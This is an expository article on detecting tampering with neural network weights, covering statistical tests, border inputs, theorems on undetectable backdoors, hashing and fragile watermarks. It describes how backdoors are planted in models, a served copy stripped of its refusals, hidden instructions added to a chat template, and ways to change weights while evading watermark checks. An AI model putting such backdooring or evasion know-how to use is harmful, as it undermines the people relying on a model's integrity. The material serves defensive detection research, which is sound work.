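# Detecting unauthorised changes to neural networks with and without access to the weights

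## What counts as a change, what the checker can see, and how detection is scored

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who can write to the file or memory that holds the weights can change what the network does, and the changed network may still handle ordinary requests much as before. Research on detecting such changes aims to help the people who rely on a network notice them. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces the field to 2019, when a group at Princeton looked for inputs on which a classifier's output would shift if somebody altered its weights even slightly. Much of the newer work concerns language models that customers use over the internet through an API, which takes a prompt and returns an answer.

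Suppose a company tests a freely downloadable language model, approves it, and pays a cloud provider to serve it. Some months later, the company wants to know whether the provider is still running the approved weights, but it cannot inspect the provider's machines. The provider may have switched to a cheaper version, or an intruder may have replaced the model.

Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open models, reported in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) that an unauthorised party had replaced one deployment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with an "abliterated" copy, meaning one modified to reduce or remove its refusals. The copy answered requests for 53 hours. When the company later tested the modified weights, scores on two capability benchmarks were unchanged, but refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, had fallen from 98 of 100 to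 1. A customer who spot-checked ordinary questions during those 53 hours would probably not have noticed the change.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) frame the customer's problem as a hypothesis test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the approved model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for whatever the provider is running. The null hypothesis is that P and Q agree on every prompt the customer might send, and the alternative is that they differ on some.

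### Kinds of change

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, adjusting the weights step by step to make the new examples more likely outputs. Full fine-tuning changes nearly all of the weights. A variant that takes less compute freezes most layers and trains the rest; Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, include a version that trains only the last three. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weight matrices fixed, trains a pair of thin matrices beside each one, and adds their product to it. The resulting change is usually far smaller than with full fine-tuning. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how far training moved the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One step of full fine-tuning moved them 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and one step of LoRA moved them 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. After 256 steps, LoRA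 had still moved them 250 times less.

Pruning sets some weights to zero, often the smallest, and leaves the others unchanged. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a small set of values, 256 with eight bits or 16 with four. Both make a model cheaper to run, so a provider has a motive to do either.

A backdoor is a planted response to a trigger. The standard example is an image classifier that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carries a certain mark. Attackers commonly insert backdoors by fine-tuning on data that includes examples pairing the trigger with the desired response. Hu and colleagues used 500 such examples among 5,000. A backdoor inserted this way changes the weights as any other fine-tune does and differs only in its training data.

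Bit flips are a rarer kind of change, in which an attacker disturbs the memory chips to alter single bits of the stored weights. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by more than 10³⁸, so a few flips can wreck a model while leaving almost every weight unchanged.

The term "watermark removal" describes the purpose of a change more than the technique used. Owners put robust watermarks into models to prove ownership, and others may try to erase them by fine-tuning, pruning or compressing the model. Some watermarks are in the software that picks each next word, so removing them doesn't change the weights.

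The largest change is outright replacement. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found an endpoint (one provider's address for one model) that advertised Llama 4 Maverick but served Gemma 4, a model from a different developer. Cai and colleagues also consider partial replacement, in which a provider sends a random share of requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the right one. This moves Q closer to P and makes the swap harder to detect.

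A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. A provider may edit the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a user's message), change the sampling temperature, or run the model on different chips. Researchers disagree about whether these count as changes. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on log probabilities, count any lasting shift in the outputs, because any such shift can break an application or spoil a replication. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether the weights are the same at two moments, although its test also reacts to other causes. An alarm triggered by new chips is a false alarm for the company in the example, which approved a set of weights, but it may be a useful warning for a scientist repeating an experiment.

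### What the checker can see

With black-box access, the checker sends inputs and sees only final answers, such as text or a class label. Grey-box access adds some numerical detail. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which can make small changes much easier to detect. Suppose a change lowers the top token's probability from 0.90 to 0.89. Log probabilities show the drop immediately if they vary little enough between repeated queries. A checker who could only count sampled answers would need roughly 15,000 from each version to detect it with reasonable confidence.

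White-box access means reading the weights and running the model's internals. A checker with this access can often compute a hash of the model file, a short digest that changes if any bit of the file does. But Gao, Cheng and Yin point out that the person who wants to check frequently has no file to hash, and that a harmless edit, such as a new comment in the file, also changes the digest. Attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the weights a remote machine has loaded, can give some of the same assurance without the file, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

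Only some endpoints offer grey-box access. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned log probabilities on request. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek offered up to 20 log probabilities per token, while Anthropic and AWS Bedrock offered none. Providers can also withdraw this access or make it more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began to refuse requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which ruled out the cheap one-token queries that Chauvin and colleagues had relied on.

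A label such as "black-box" is still incomplete, because building a test and running it can require different kinds of access. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, call their method black-box tamper detection. Anyone can run it using only text answers, but the model's owner needs the original weights to prepare the prompts. Chauvin and colleagues, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore classify the same method as white-box. Neither label is wrong, but Gao, Cheng and Yin avoid the confusion by classifying each method twice, once for generating the test and once for detection.

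Other tests need a reference copy, which can be an intact version of the model or a record of its outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of text answers from the API with a sample from the reference, which may be the published weights or the same API at an earlier date. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based uniformity test with a stricter requirement, since it takes only text from the API but needs a copy of the model running locally. The checker works out how highly the local copy ranks the API's tokens, using about 100 completions from the local copy for comparison. If the provider is honest, the ranks should be spread evenly. The least demanding tests need no weights and no local copy at any stage. One of these uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie or nearly tie as the model's top choice. The checker finds them by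 sending the API the same prompt several times.

| Test | Needed to prepare it | Needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| ESF and RESF | Original weights | Text answers |
| Model equality testing | Text answers from a reference copy, or from the same API earlier | Text answers |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A local reference copy and its probabilities | Text answers, plus the local copy |
| Log probability tracking | Earlier log probabilities from the same API | Log probabilities |
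| Border inputs | Earlier text answers from the same API | Text answers |

The middle column limits what an alarm, or the lack of one, can mean. If the company prepares its test from the API's earlier answers, it can learn whether the endpoint has changed since then, but not whether the approved weights were there to begin with. If the weights were swapped before the first recording, the swapped model becomes the baseline. To rule out an earlier swap, the company needs its own reference copy or prompts that the model's owner prepared. For a closed model, only the owner can supply those prompts, and Bai and colleagues assume that a trusted third party stores them and hands them out.

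### Three different questions

Tamper detection checks whether a model differs at all from its reference copy. A lineage test checks whether one model derives from another despite later changes, as when an owner suspects that a competitor's product was built from their model. A separate question is what a change does to the model, such as whether it has lost skill, stopped refusing requests, or learned to respond to a trigger.

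Tamper detection and lineage testing have opposite requirements. To detect tampering, Bai and colleagues pick prompts whose answers are likely to change with the smallest shift in the weights. Such prompts are useless for lineage testing, because fine-tuning a stolen model will break the match. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, a lineage test with access to hidden layers. REEF compares two models' internal activations on the same inputs to find similarities that survive fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. Lineage tests without such access also exist, but *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a significant performance gap between the two kinds.

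Parikh's audit shows that identifying a model and comparing its providers can give different results. He put 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a sound", to 96 endpoints and compared the replies with profiles of 94 known models. Of the endpoints, 92 were identified as the model they claimed to serve. A separate comparison of each endpoint with other providers of the same model flagged 22 as different, and 18 of those 22 were still identified as the claimed model. Both results can be right, because two hosts may run recognisably the same model with different settings, such as those for reasoning. A close match also does not prove that one model derives from another. Parikh makes this point about Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and Qwen3 235B, which he found were each other's nearest neighbours.

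Finding out what a change does is another task. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) includes a version in which an AI agent gets a limited number of queries to a model before and after fine-tuning and must describe what the training was for. Model developers more often check for lost skill. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a tool that lets users compare a host's benchmark scores with the developer's. This is useful against sloppy hosting, but the abliterated DeepSeek copy would probably have passed a capability benchmark. A sufficiently sensitive tamper test should have flagged the copy, and a good lineage test would have correctly confirmed that it came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but only harmful requests would have revealed what was wrong with it.

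Some researchers try to judge whether a change is harmful as well as detect it. Gao, Cheng and Yin describe a "semi-fragile" watermark for classifiers that survives pruning and quantisation but breaks under a backdoor attack. They say its weakness is that nobody has a reliable way to set the balance between benign and malicious changes for different situations. That seems hard to avoid, since a provider's routine update and an attacker's fine-tune can move the weights by the same amount.

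### Scoring a test

A test's detection rate, also called power, is the share of changed models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unchanged models it flags. False positives are hard to avoid with language models because an unchanged model does not reproduce its outputs exactly. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to local copies of two models, and the outputs never matched exactly, even though the models always chose the most probable next token. The likely causes are differences in software and in the order in which chips do arithmetic.

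A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a test that flags every model detects 100% of changes. Suppose a checker tests 1,000 endpoints, 10 of which have changed, and detects 9 of the 10. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test also flags about 50 of the 990 unchanged endpoints, so roughly one alarm in seven is real. At 0.1%, it flags about one unchanged endpoint, so about nine alarms in ten are real.

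Any published false positive rate also depends on what the researchers held fixed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin set theirs at 5%, which assumes that the API and the reference use the same settings. Parikh cites a study, AgentProv, in which a provider served the correct weights but added a system prompt. Model equality testing then rejected the model 67% of the time, and the rank-based test rejected it 53% of the time.

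A test that is run repeatedly needs a much lower false positive rate. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 5% false positive rate produces about 438 false alarms per endpoint, too many for anyone to keep checking. Hu and colleagues report rates between 0.01% and 1.52%, depending on the model and the number of prompts, which would give between about one and 133 false alarms a year if the test ran hourly. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services every hour, they raised an alarm only if the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. Such a high threshold reduces false alarms but presumably misses some small changes.

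Most tests produce a score and leave the threshold to the user, so researchers often summarise them with the ROC AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed model scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting half. A ROC AUC of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. It is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over thresholds that no monitoring service could use. If the scores of changed and unchanged models follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of about 57% at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, roughly what hourly checks need, the same test detects about 3% of changes in a single run.

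## What theory says can and cannot be detected at each level of access

How often a test catches a change depends on both the test's design and how much information the model's answers contain. Statistical theory gives the highest detection rate that any test could reach from the information in a given number of answers, and it shows which prompts are worth sending. Cryptographers have also proved that some changes are infeasible to find, however well the checker chooses the prompts.

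### The evidence in one answer

Hu and colleagues write a model's weights as a single vector, θ₀. The null hypothesis is that the weights are still θ₀, and the alternative is that they are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the change in each weight. The checker sends a prompt x and records the first token y of the answer. The unchanged model produces y with probability p₀(y | x), and the changed model with probability p₁(y | x).

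A token is evidence only if one version of the model is more likely to produce it than the other. The standard measure of its strength is the log-likelihood ratio, log [p₀(y | x) / p₁(y | x)], which is positive when the unchanged model is more likely to produce the token and negative when the changed model is. If the answers are independent, the checker can add their ratios and raise an alarm when the total falls below a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no other test for a given change has a higher detection rate at the same false positive rate.

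If nothing has changed, the average ratio per query is

D(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ_y p₀(y | x) · log [p₀(y | x) / p₁(y | x)]

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the weights have changed, the average evidence for the change is the same sum with p₀ and p₁ swapped. The two values are nearly equal for small changes.

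In the earlier example, the top token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.89. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is about 0.0005, so a single answer gives almost no evidence of the change. A checker who knew the old probabilities exactly would need about 7,700 answers to detect the drop 90% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. If the checker also had to estimate these probabilities, they would need twice as many answers from each version, which is the earlier figure of roughly 15,000.

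To relate D to the weights, expand log p₁ around θ₀. The first-order term averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one and whatever some tokens gain, others lose. The second-order term remains:

D(p₀ ‖ p₁) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F(x) Δ

F_ij(x) = Σ_y p₀(y | x) · [∂ log p₀(y | x) / ∂θ_i] · [∂ log p₀(y | x) / ∂θ_j]

The evidence in one sampled answer is approximately ½ Δᵀ F(x) Δ, where Δ is the change to the weights and F(x) is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. The error in this approximation shrinks with the cube of the size of the change. Each diagonal entry of F(x) measures how strongly the log probabilities respond when a single weight changes, and each off-diagonal entry measures whether two weights shift them in the same direction or in opposite directions. The product Δᵀ F(x) Δ is the mean squared shift in log probability that the change causes.

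The number of queries needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so a change half the size needs four times as many. In the earlier comparison of single training steps, LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning did. If both moved the weights in equally visible directions, a black-box checker would need about nine million times as many answers to detect the LoRA step. The directions may well not be equally visible, so the number of training steps or the distance moved is only a rough guide to how hard a change is to detect.

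The checker cannot control Δ but can choose x, and F(x) differs greatly between prompts. Hu and colleagues therefore search for prompts with high Fisher information, using a proxy that takes less computation. To this order of approximation, however, the first token of one answer can reveal changes in at most V − 1 independent directions, where V is the vocabulary size. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and several billion weights, so changes in nearly all directions are undetectable with any one prompt, though a different prompt can reveal some of them.

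More access makes detection easier. A grey-box checker reads the shift in log probability directly, so only numerical noise in the reported values can hide it. A white-box checker with a reference copy reads the weight change Δ itself, so it can detect a change in any direction.

### Why ties between tokens help

Chauvin and colleagues, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, turn this into a formula for the best possible detection rate. They write the change as a step of size ε in a direction h, and they let ε shrink as the number of answers n grows, so that ε = s/√n for some constant s. Otherwise the problem becomes trivial or hopeless as n increases. With a false positive rate of α, the best test then misses the change with a probability that approaches

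Φ(Q_α − s · SNR(h))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Q_α is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α. SNR(h) is a signal-to-noise ratio whose square is hᵀ F(x) h, the earlier Fisher term for a step of unit length. s² · SNR²(h) is twice the total evidence expected from all n answers.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the best test misses 74% of changes when s · SNR(h) is 1, 36% when it is 2 and 9% when it is 3. At the 0.01% rate suited to hourly checks, it still misses 76% when s · SNR(h) is 3. Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 0.01% while keeping a 90% detection rate takes about three times as many answers. These figures assume that the direction of the change is known in advance. Real checkers don't know it, so they will do worse.

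The checker can also often set the temperature. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token, divides the scores by the temperature τ and converts the results into probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues show that for such a model

SNR²(h) = (variance of the logit shifts) / τ²

where the variance is over the tokens, each weighted by its probability. Lowering the temperature makes the denominator smaller, which helps. It also concentrates the probability on the leading token, which reduces the variance. Which effect wins depends on whether another token ties with the leader.

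The table gives SNR² for a model choosing between two tokens, when the change moves their logits apart by one unit per unit step.

| Temperature | Exact tie | One token leads by 0.1 | One token leads by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | below 10⁻⁸⁰ |

Chauvin and colleagues prove the general pattern and call it a phase transition. As the temperature falls to zero, SNR² goes to zero if one token has the highest logit, and to infinity if two or more share it. With a clear leader, a model at very low temperature outputs the same token every time, and a slight change in the weights doesn't alter that. With an exact tie, the model picks between the tied tokens at random, and the slightest change that puts one ahead makes the model output that token every time. Prompts that produce such ties are the border inputs described earlier.

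The infinite limit holds only if the change shifts the logits of at least two tied tokens by different amounts. Chauvin and colleagues show that almost every direction of change satisfies this condition, because the model's last layer has separate weights for each token. A direction drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability one, but nobody who alters a model picks the direction that way. Someone doing an ordinary fine-tune has no reason to preserve a tie, but an attacker who knew the checker's prompts could try to, and the theorem does not rule out their succeeding.

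If logits were arbitrary real numbers, exact ties would essentially never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they observe to limited numerical precision and variation between runs. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same number. When two logits are nearly tied, small differences in arithmetic can also change which token has the highest logit from one run to the next.

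Rounding also limits how literally we can take the theorem. If two logits tie only because they round to the same value, a small enough change may leave both rounded values unchanged. A real border input is therefore highly sensitive, but its sensitivity probably has a limit.

### A worked example with two tied tokens

Suppose two tokens tie exactly, so that at very low temperature the unchanged model gives each half the time. The checker collects 50 reference samples, and later 3 test samples. Chauvin and colleagues analyse a simple rule for this situation, which is to raise an alarm if either set contains a token that is missing from the other. For k tied tokens, n₁ reference samples and n₂ test samples, they prove that

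false positive rate ≤ k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With k = 2, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 3, the first term is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the second is 2 × (1/2)³, so the bound is 25%, the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. With 10 test samples, the second term falls to 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

Missed changes are a much smaller problem. If the changed model always gives one of the two original tokens, the rule misses the change only when all 50 reference samples were that token, which has a probability below one in 10¹⁵. This calculation covers only changes that break the tie, and it assumes that the samples are independent.

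A cleverer rule would help little. When both sets contain n samples, Chauvin and colleagues prove that the false positive rate and the miss rate of any test add up to at least 2^−(n+1). Their bounds for the simple rule add up to 5 × 2^−n, ten times as much. Adding four samples to each set would more than make up the difference.

An hourly check with a false positive rate of 0.2% could still raise 17 false alarms a year. The checker could lower the rate by taking more samples on the same prompt, since each additional sample halves it. But more samples don't help if the change leaves the tie on that prompt intact, either because of rounding or because it shifts both logits almost equally. A change that preserves the tie on one prompt will probably break the ties on some others.

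If the checker applied the rule to each prompt and raised an alarm at any mismatch, five prompts with three test samples each would produce a false alarm for an unchanged model about 76% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the reference and test samples for each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequencies, and average it over the prompts.

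If the reference samples for a prompt split evenly between two tokens, three test samples give a distance of 1/6 when they split two to one and 1/2 when they are all the same token. An unchanged model gives an average distance of 1/4. Its average over five prompts reaches 1/2 only if every prompt produces three identical tokens, which happens about 0.1% of the time. A change that breaks all five ties, so that each prompt always produces the same token, gives 1/2 every time. A checker who wants to catch changes that break only some of the ties can set a lower threshold and accept more false alarms. In experiments, spreading queries over several prompts also worked better than using the same number on one prompt.

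### Changes that queries cannot find

In the cases so far, the change altered the outputs on some prompt the checker could feasibly find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a change need not do this. They consider a client who pays an untrusted provider to train a classifier with two possible labels. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any input to get the opposite label. In their example, a bank orders a loan classifier, and the provider then sells applicants small edits to their details that guarantee approval.

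Their theorem on black-box access assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, exist. Most of cryptography depends on these functions. If they do exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the original by sending inputs. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The result covers any kind of classifier, including deep networks.

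The construction also has the stronger property that even a checker who can query both the original model and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. The KL divergence D is therefore zero for every input the checker has a realistic chance of trying, so even a million queries provide no evidence.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem on border inputs, which concerns small shifts of the existing weights in almost every direction, because the attacker here deliberately designs a change that is not a small shift. It does show that no black-box tamper test, however sensitive, can rule out a carefully designed backdoor. Log probabilities would presumably not help either if the altered model reproduced the original ones exactly on ordinary inputs, although the theorem is about labels.

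### Changes that reading the weights cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide their black-box backdoor from someone who can read the weights. Their separate theorems for that case cover far fewer models. One applies to networks trained with random Fourier features, a method that gives a single hidden layer random weights and trains only the output layer. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored version of such a network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar theorem, under a different hardness assumption, covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron.

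These results cover only a small range of models, and they have other weaknesses. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can learn how to trigger the backdoor on any other input. The 2022 theorems also did not prove that the key gives its holder an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the key gives no advantage in the Fourier construction, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs.

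Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, using a different kind of backdoor. Its owner can take any input and produce a different one that the model maps to almost the same output. Such a pair could, for example, make a system treat two different items as a match. They define the backdoor's strength as the smallest distance between outputs that an efficient algorithm can achieve without the backdoor, divided by the largest distance that the owner ever gets with it. A strength above 1 means that the owner always gets closer outputs than any efficient algorithm can without the backdoor.

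Their main theorem applies to feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in one direction, that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. It compresses n inputs into m values, with m much smaller than n, and training leaves it fixed.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors.
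- The inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range, as pixel values are.

By the theorem, every efficient training algorithm that produces such networks has an efficient backdoored version with two properties. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most about √(m/n). The backdoor's strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β), where β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. Both bounds omit constants and slowly growing factors.

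Total variation distance is the largest possible gap between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 values, √(m/n) is 0.1. Ignoring the omitted factors, no test can then have a detection rate more than ten percentage points above its false positive rate. The strength in this example would be around 10²⁷/β.

This limit holds even against a checker with unlimited computing power, which is why the title says "statistically" undetectable, whereas the 2022 results hold only against efficient algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues need a cryptographic assumption, again about lattice problems, only to prove that outsiders cannot find similar pairs of inputs themselves. A checker can still gain an advantage of about √(m/n) by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the total is very slightly smaller on average in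 backdoored models. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no other test can do much better.

The theorem does not cover today's language models, because training normally adjusts their first layer and their later layers are not built to meet the second constraint. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved white-box undetectability for a class of language models, but their method requires even models without a backdoor to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers. This result depends on a hardness assumption and applies to a checker who receives only the delivered model.

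*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples installs the rule, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to recover it. Such an attacker therefore could not install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

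Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. When the secret rule was learnable, the attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn. This gives a checker limited reassurance, because the result concerns working out what the trigger is, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a customer who has never seen the backdoor activate would not have.

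### What an intact copy changes

The white-box theorems concern a checker who receives one model and must decide whether an honest training process or a backdoored one produced it. Comparing two files reveals any difference in the weights, but this checker has no earlier version to compare with. Unfamiliar weights are no sign of tampering, because two honest training runs that start from different random numbers also produce different weights.

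A checker with an intact copy of the approved network can compare it with the suspect model weight by weight. If somebody has substituted a backdoored network, the weights will differ, and these theorems don't imply that the difference is hard to detect. But they do show that it can be infeasible to decide whether the new weights contain a backdoor. Later sections cover audits that must attempt this without a reference copy.

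In the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker trains the model, so even the first version a customer receives may contain the backdoor and be useless as a reference copy. Checking the training data and algorithm may not be enough either. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their white-box backdoors require tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so a client would have to verify those as well.

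An intact copy of the model helps a checker detect the black-box backdoor only if the checker can also read the suspect model's weights. A company that can only send prompts to its cloud provider cannot use its copy to detect this kind of backdoor unless the provider allows inspection of the weights or supplies an attestation of them.

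## Checking the weights themselves, directly or by attestation

A checker who holds the weight file can find out whether it has changed by comparing its cryptographic hash with that of the approved version, without needing an intact copy. Checking is harder when the checker wants to know more than whether the file has changed, or when the file is on a machine that somebody else controls.

### Hashes and signatures

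A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest. The model's owner runs it on the weight file and publishes the digest. Anyone who later receives the file can run the same function and compare the results. Flipping one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. Nobody knows how to build a different file with the same digest in fewer than about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

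A hash function processes bits without regard to their meaning, so it detects a fine-tune, a pruned layer and a backdoor equally well. A single LoRA step can be very hard to detect from the model's answers, but it changes the digest if it changes even one stored number. If the step is so small that rounding leaves every stored number the same, the digest stays the same because the model has not changed.

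An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a digest stored beside it. Owners therefore sign the digest with a private key, and checkers verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create new signatures. To authorise an update, the owner signs the new digest. The signed data should include a version number, or an attacker could reinstall an old model whose signature is still valid.

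In the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash incident described earlier, a signature check when the weights were loaded should have exposed the abliterated copy, unless the intruder could also disable the check. Customers could not check the weights because they had no file to hash.

A single digest cannot show where a model has changed, because altering one weight and retraining the whole model both produce an unrelated digest. Hashing the model in blocks mostly solves this. With one digest per million weights, a model of seven billion weights needs 7,000 digests, or 224 kilobytes, and a mismatch identifies the altered block. But a digest cannot restore the original weights or show whether a change matters, since even a harmless edit changes the digest.

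A hash of the file also doesn't verify what happens after loading, when the server copies the weights into GPU memory and combines them with prompts and settings. The security firm Eclypsium warns of an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the running model, in a report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the operating system, graphics drivers, firmware and management processors among the places where an attacker could exploit this gap.

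An attacker can sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious web page take control of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The attacker could then add hidden instructions to a model's chat template, the text that surrounds each message, and these instructions persisted across conversations. Checking a digest of the weights alone would not have detected the change.

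### Weights that carry their own check

Fragile watermarks store the integrity check in the weights, so no separate digest has to be sent with the model. This section covers watermarks that the checker reads from the weights, and a later section covers those it tests with queries.

Abuadbba, Kim and Nepal (2021), in *DeepiSign*, hide a short secret and its digest in every layer of an image classifier. For each layer, the owner does the following:

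1. Apply a wavelet transform, which re-expresses the weights as 32 bands of coefficients, ordered from coarse pattern to fine detail.
2. Write a string that describes the layer, compute its SHA-256 digest, and merge the two.
3. Use a private list of 256 random values to choose positions within the 16 bands of fine detail.
4. Scale the coefficients so that they are positive and keep four decimal places, then overwrite the last two bits of each chosen one with two bits of the merged secret.
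5. Undo the scaling and the transform, which gives slightly altered weights.

The checker needs the same private list. They repeat the transform, read the bits from the same positions, hash the recovered string and compare the result with the recovered digest.

Abuadbba and colleagues tested four small image classifiers, trained on up to three standard datasets, against three attacks: retraining with a backdoor, swapping two output classes, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. The check flagged every attacked model and no untouched ones. After the attacks, between 46% and 71% of the hidden bits were wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random bits. Marking did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, one of the classifiers scored 67.71% both before and after marking.

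These results are weaker evidence than they look because the digest covers the hidden string, not the weights. Each layer holds at most 8,192 hidden bits, which occupy 4,096 coefficients, while one layer of the ResNet18 classifier has about 1.2 million weights. Retraining changes nearly all the weights, which scrambles the mark, but Abuadbba and colleagues did not test an attacker who alters only a few. Someone who knew the method could also apply the transform, change only the 16 bands that never carry hidden bits, and then reverse the transform. In principle the mark would survive, apart from rounding errors, even if the attacker didn't know the private list.

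Self-embedding schemes aim to locate and repair damage by storing part of each weight inside another. Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea for neural networks in 2022. Their scheme used the 12 lowest bits of each weight and could locate damage to within a block. *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to single weights.

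The scheme starts with weights stored as 32-bit numbers, each with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. It keeps the top 11 bits of each weight, reserves the twelfth for correcting accuracy, and fills the other 20 with check bits. The owner shuffles a layer's weights with a secret key and joins them in a ring, so that each has a predecessor. The first 11 check bits combine the weight's own top bits, its predecessor's top bits and the key by XOR, an operation that reverses itself when repeated. The last nine check bits are the remainder after dividing the number formed by the preceding 23 bits by 512.

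To check a layer, the owner recomputes all 20 bits for every weight. A random replacement value has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. When a weight fails, the owner applies XOR to the next weight in the ring to recover the damaged weight's sign, exponent and first two fraction bits, which restores its value to within about 20%.

The nine-bit check in the published formula is the remainder after dividing a binary number by 512, which equals the number's last nine bits. The check would therefore miss a change to the sign or exponent, which only the XOR bits would reveal. Gao and colleagues allow a different hash function, which would fix the problem.

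Overwriting 20 bits per weight reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, the deepest of the four image classifiers tested, from 73.93% to 58.27%. Gao and colleagues raised it to 74.01% by setting the reserved bit in each weight to whichever value reduced the training error. They kept an adjustment only if it raised accuracy on the test images, so the small gain over the original model may be specific to those images.

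The repair test replaced randomly chosen weights in the first layer with random values. The three larger models recovered well as long as the attack changed no more than about 20% of that layer's weights. The design suggests a reason for this limit, since each damaged weight is repaired from a neighbour. If an attack changes a random 20% of the weights, a fifth of the damaged ones have a neighbour that is also damaged and cannot be repaired from it.

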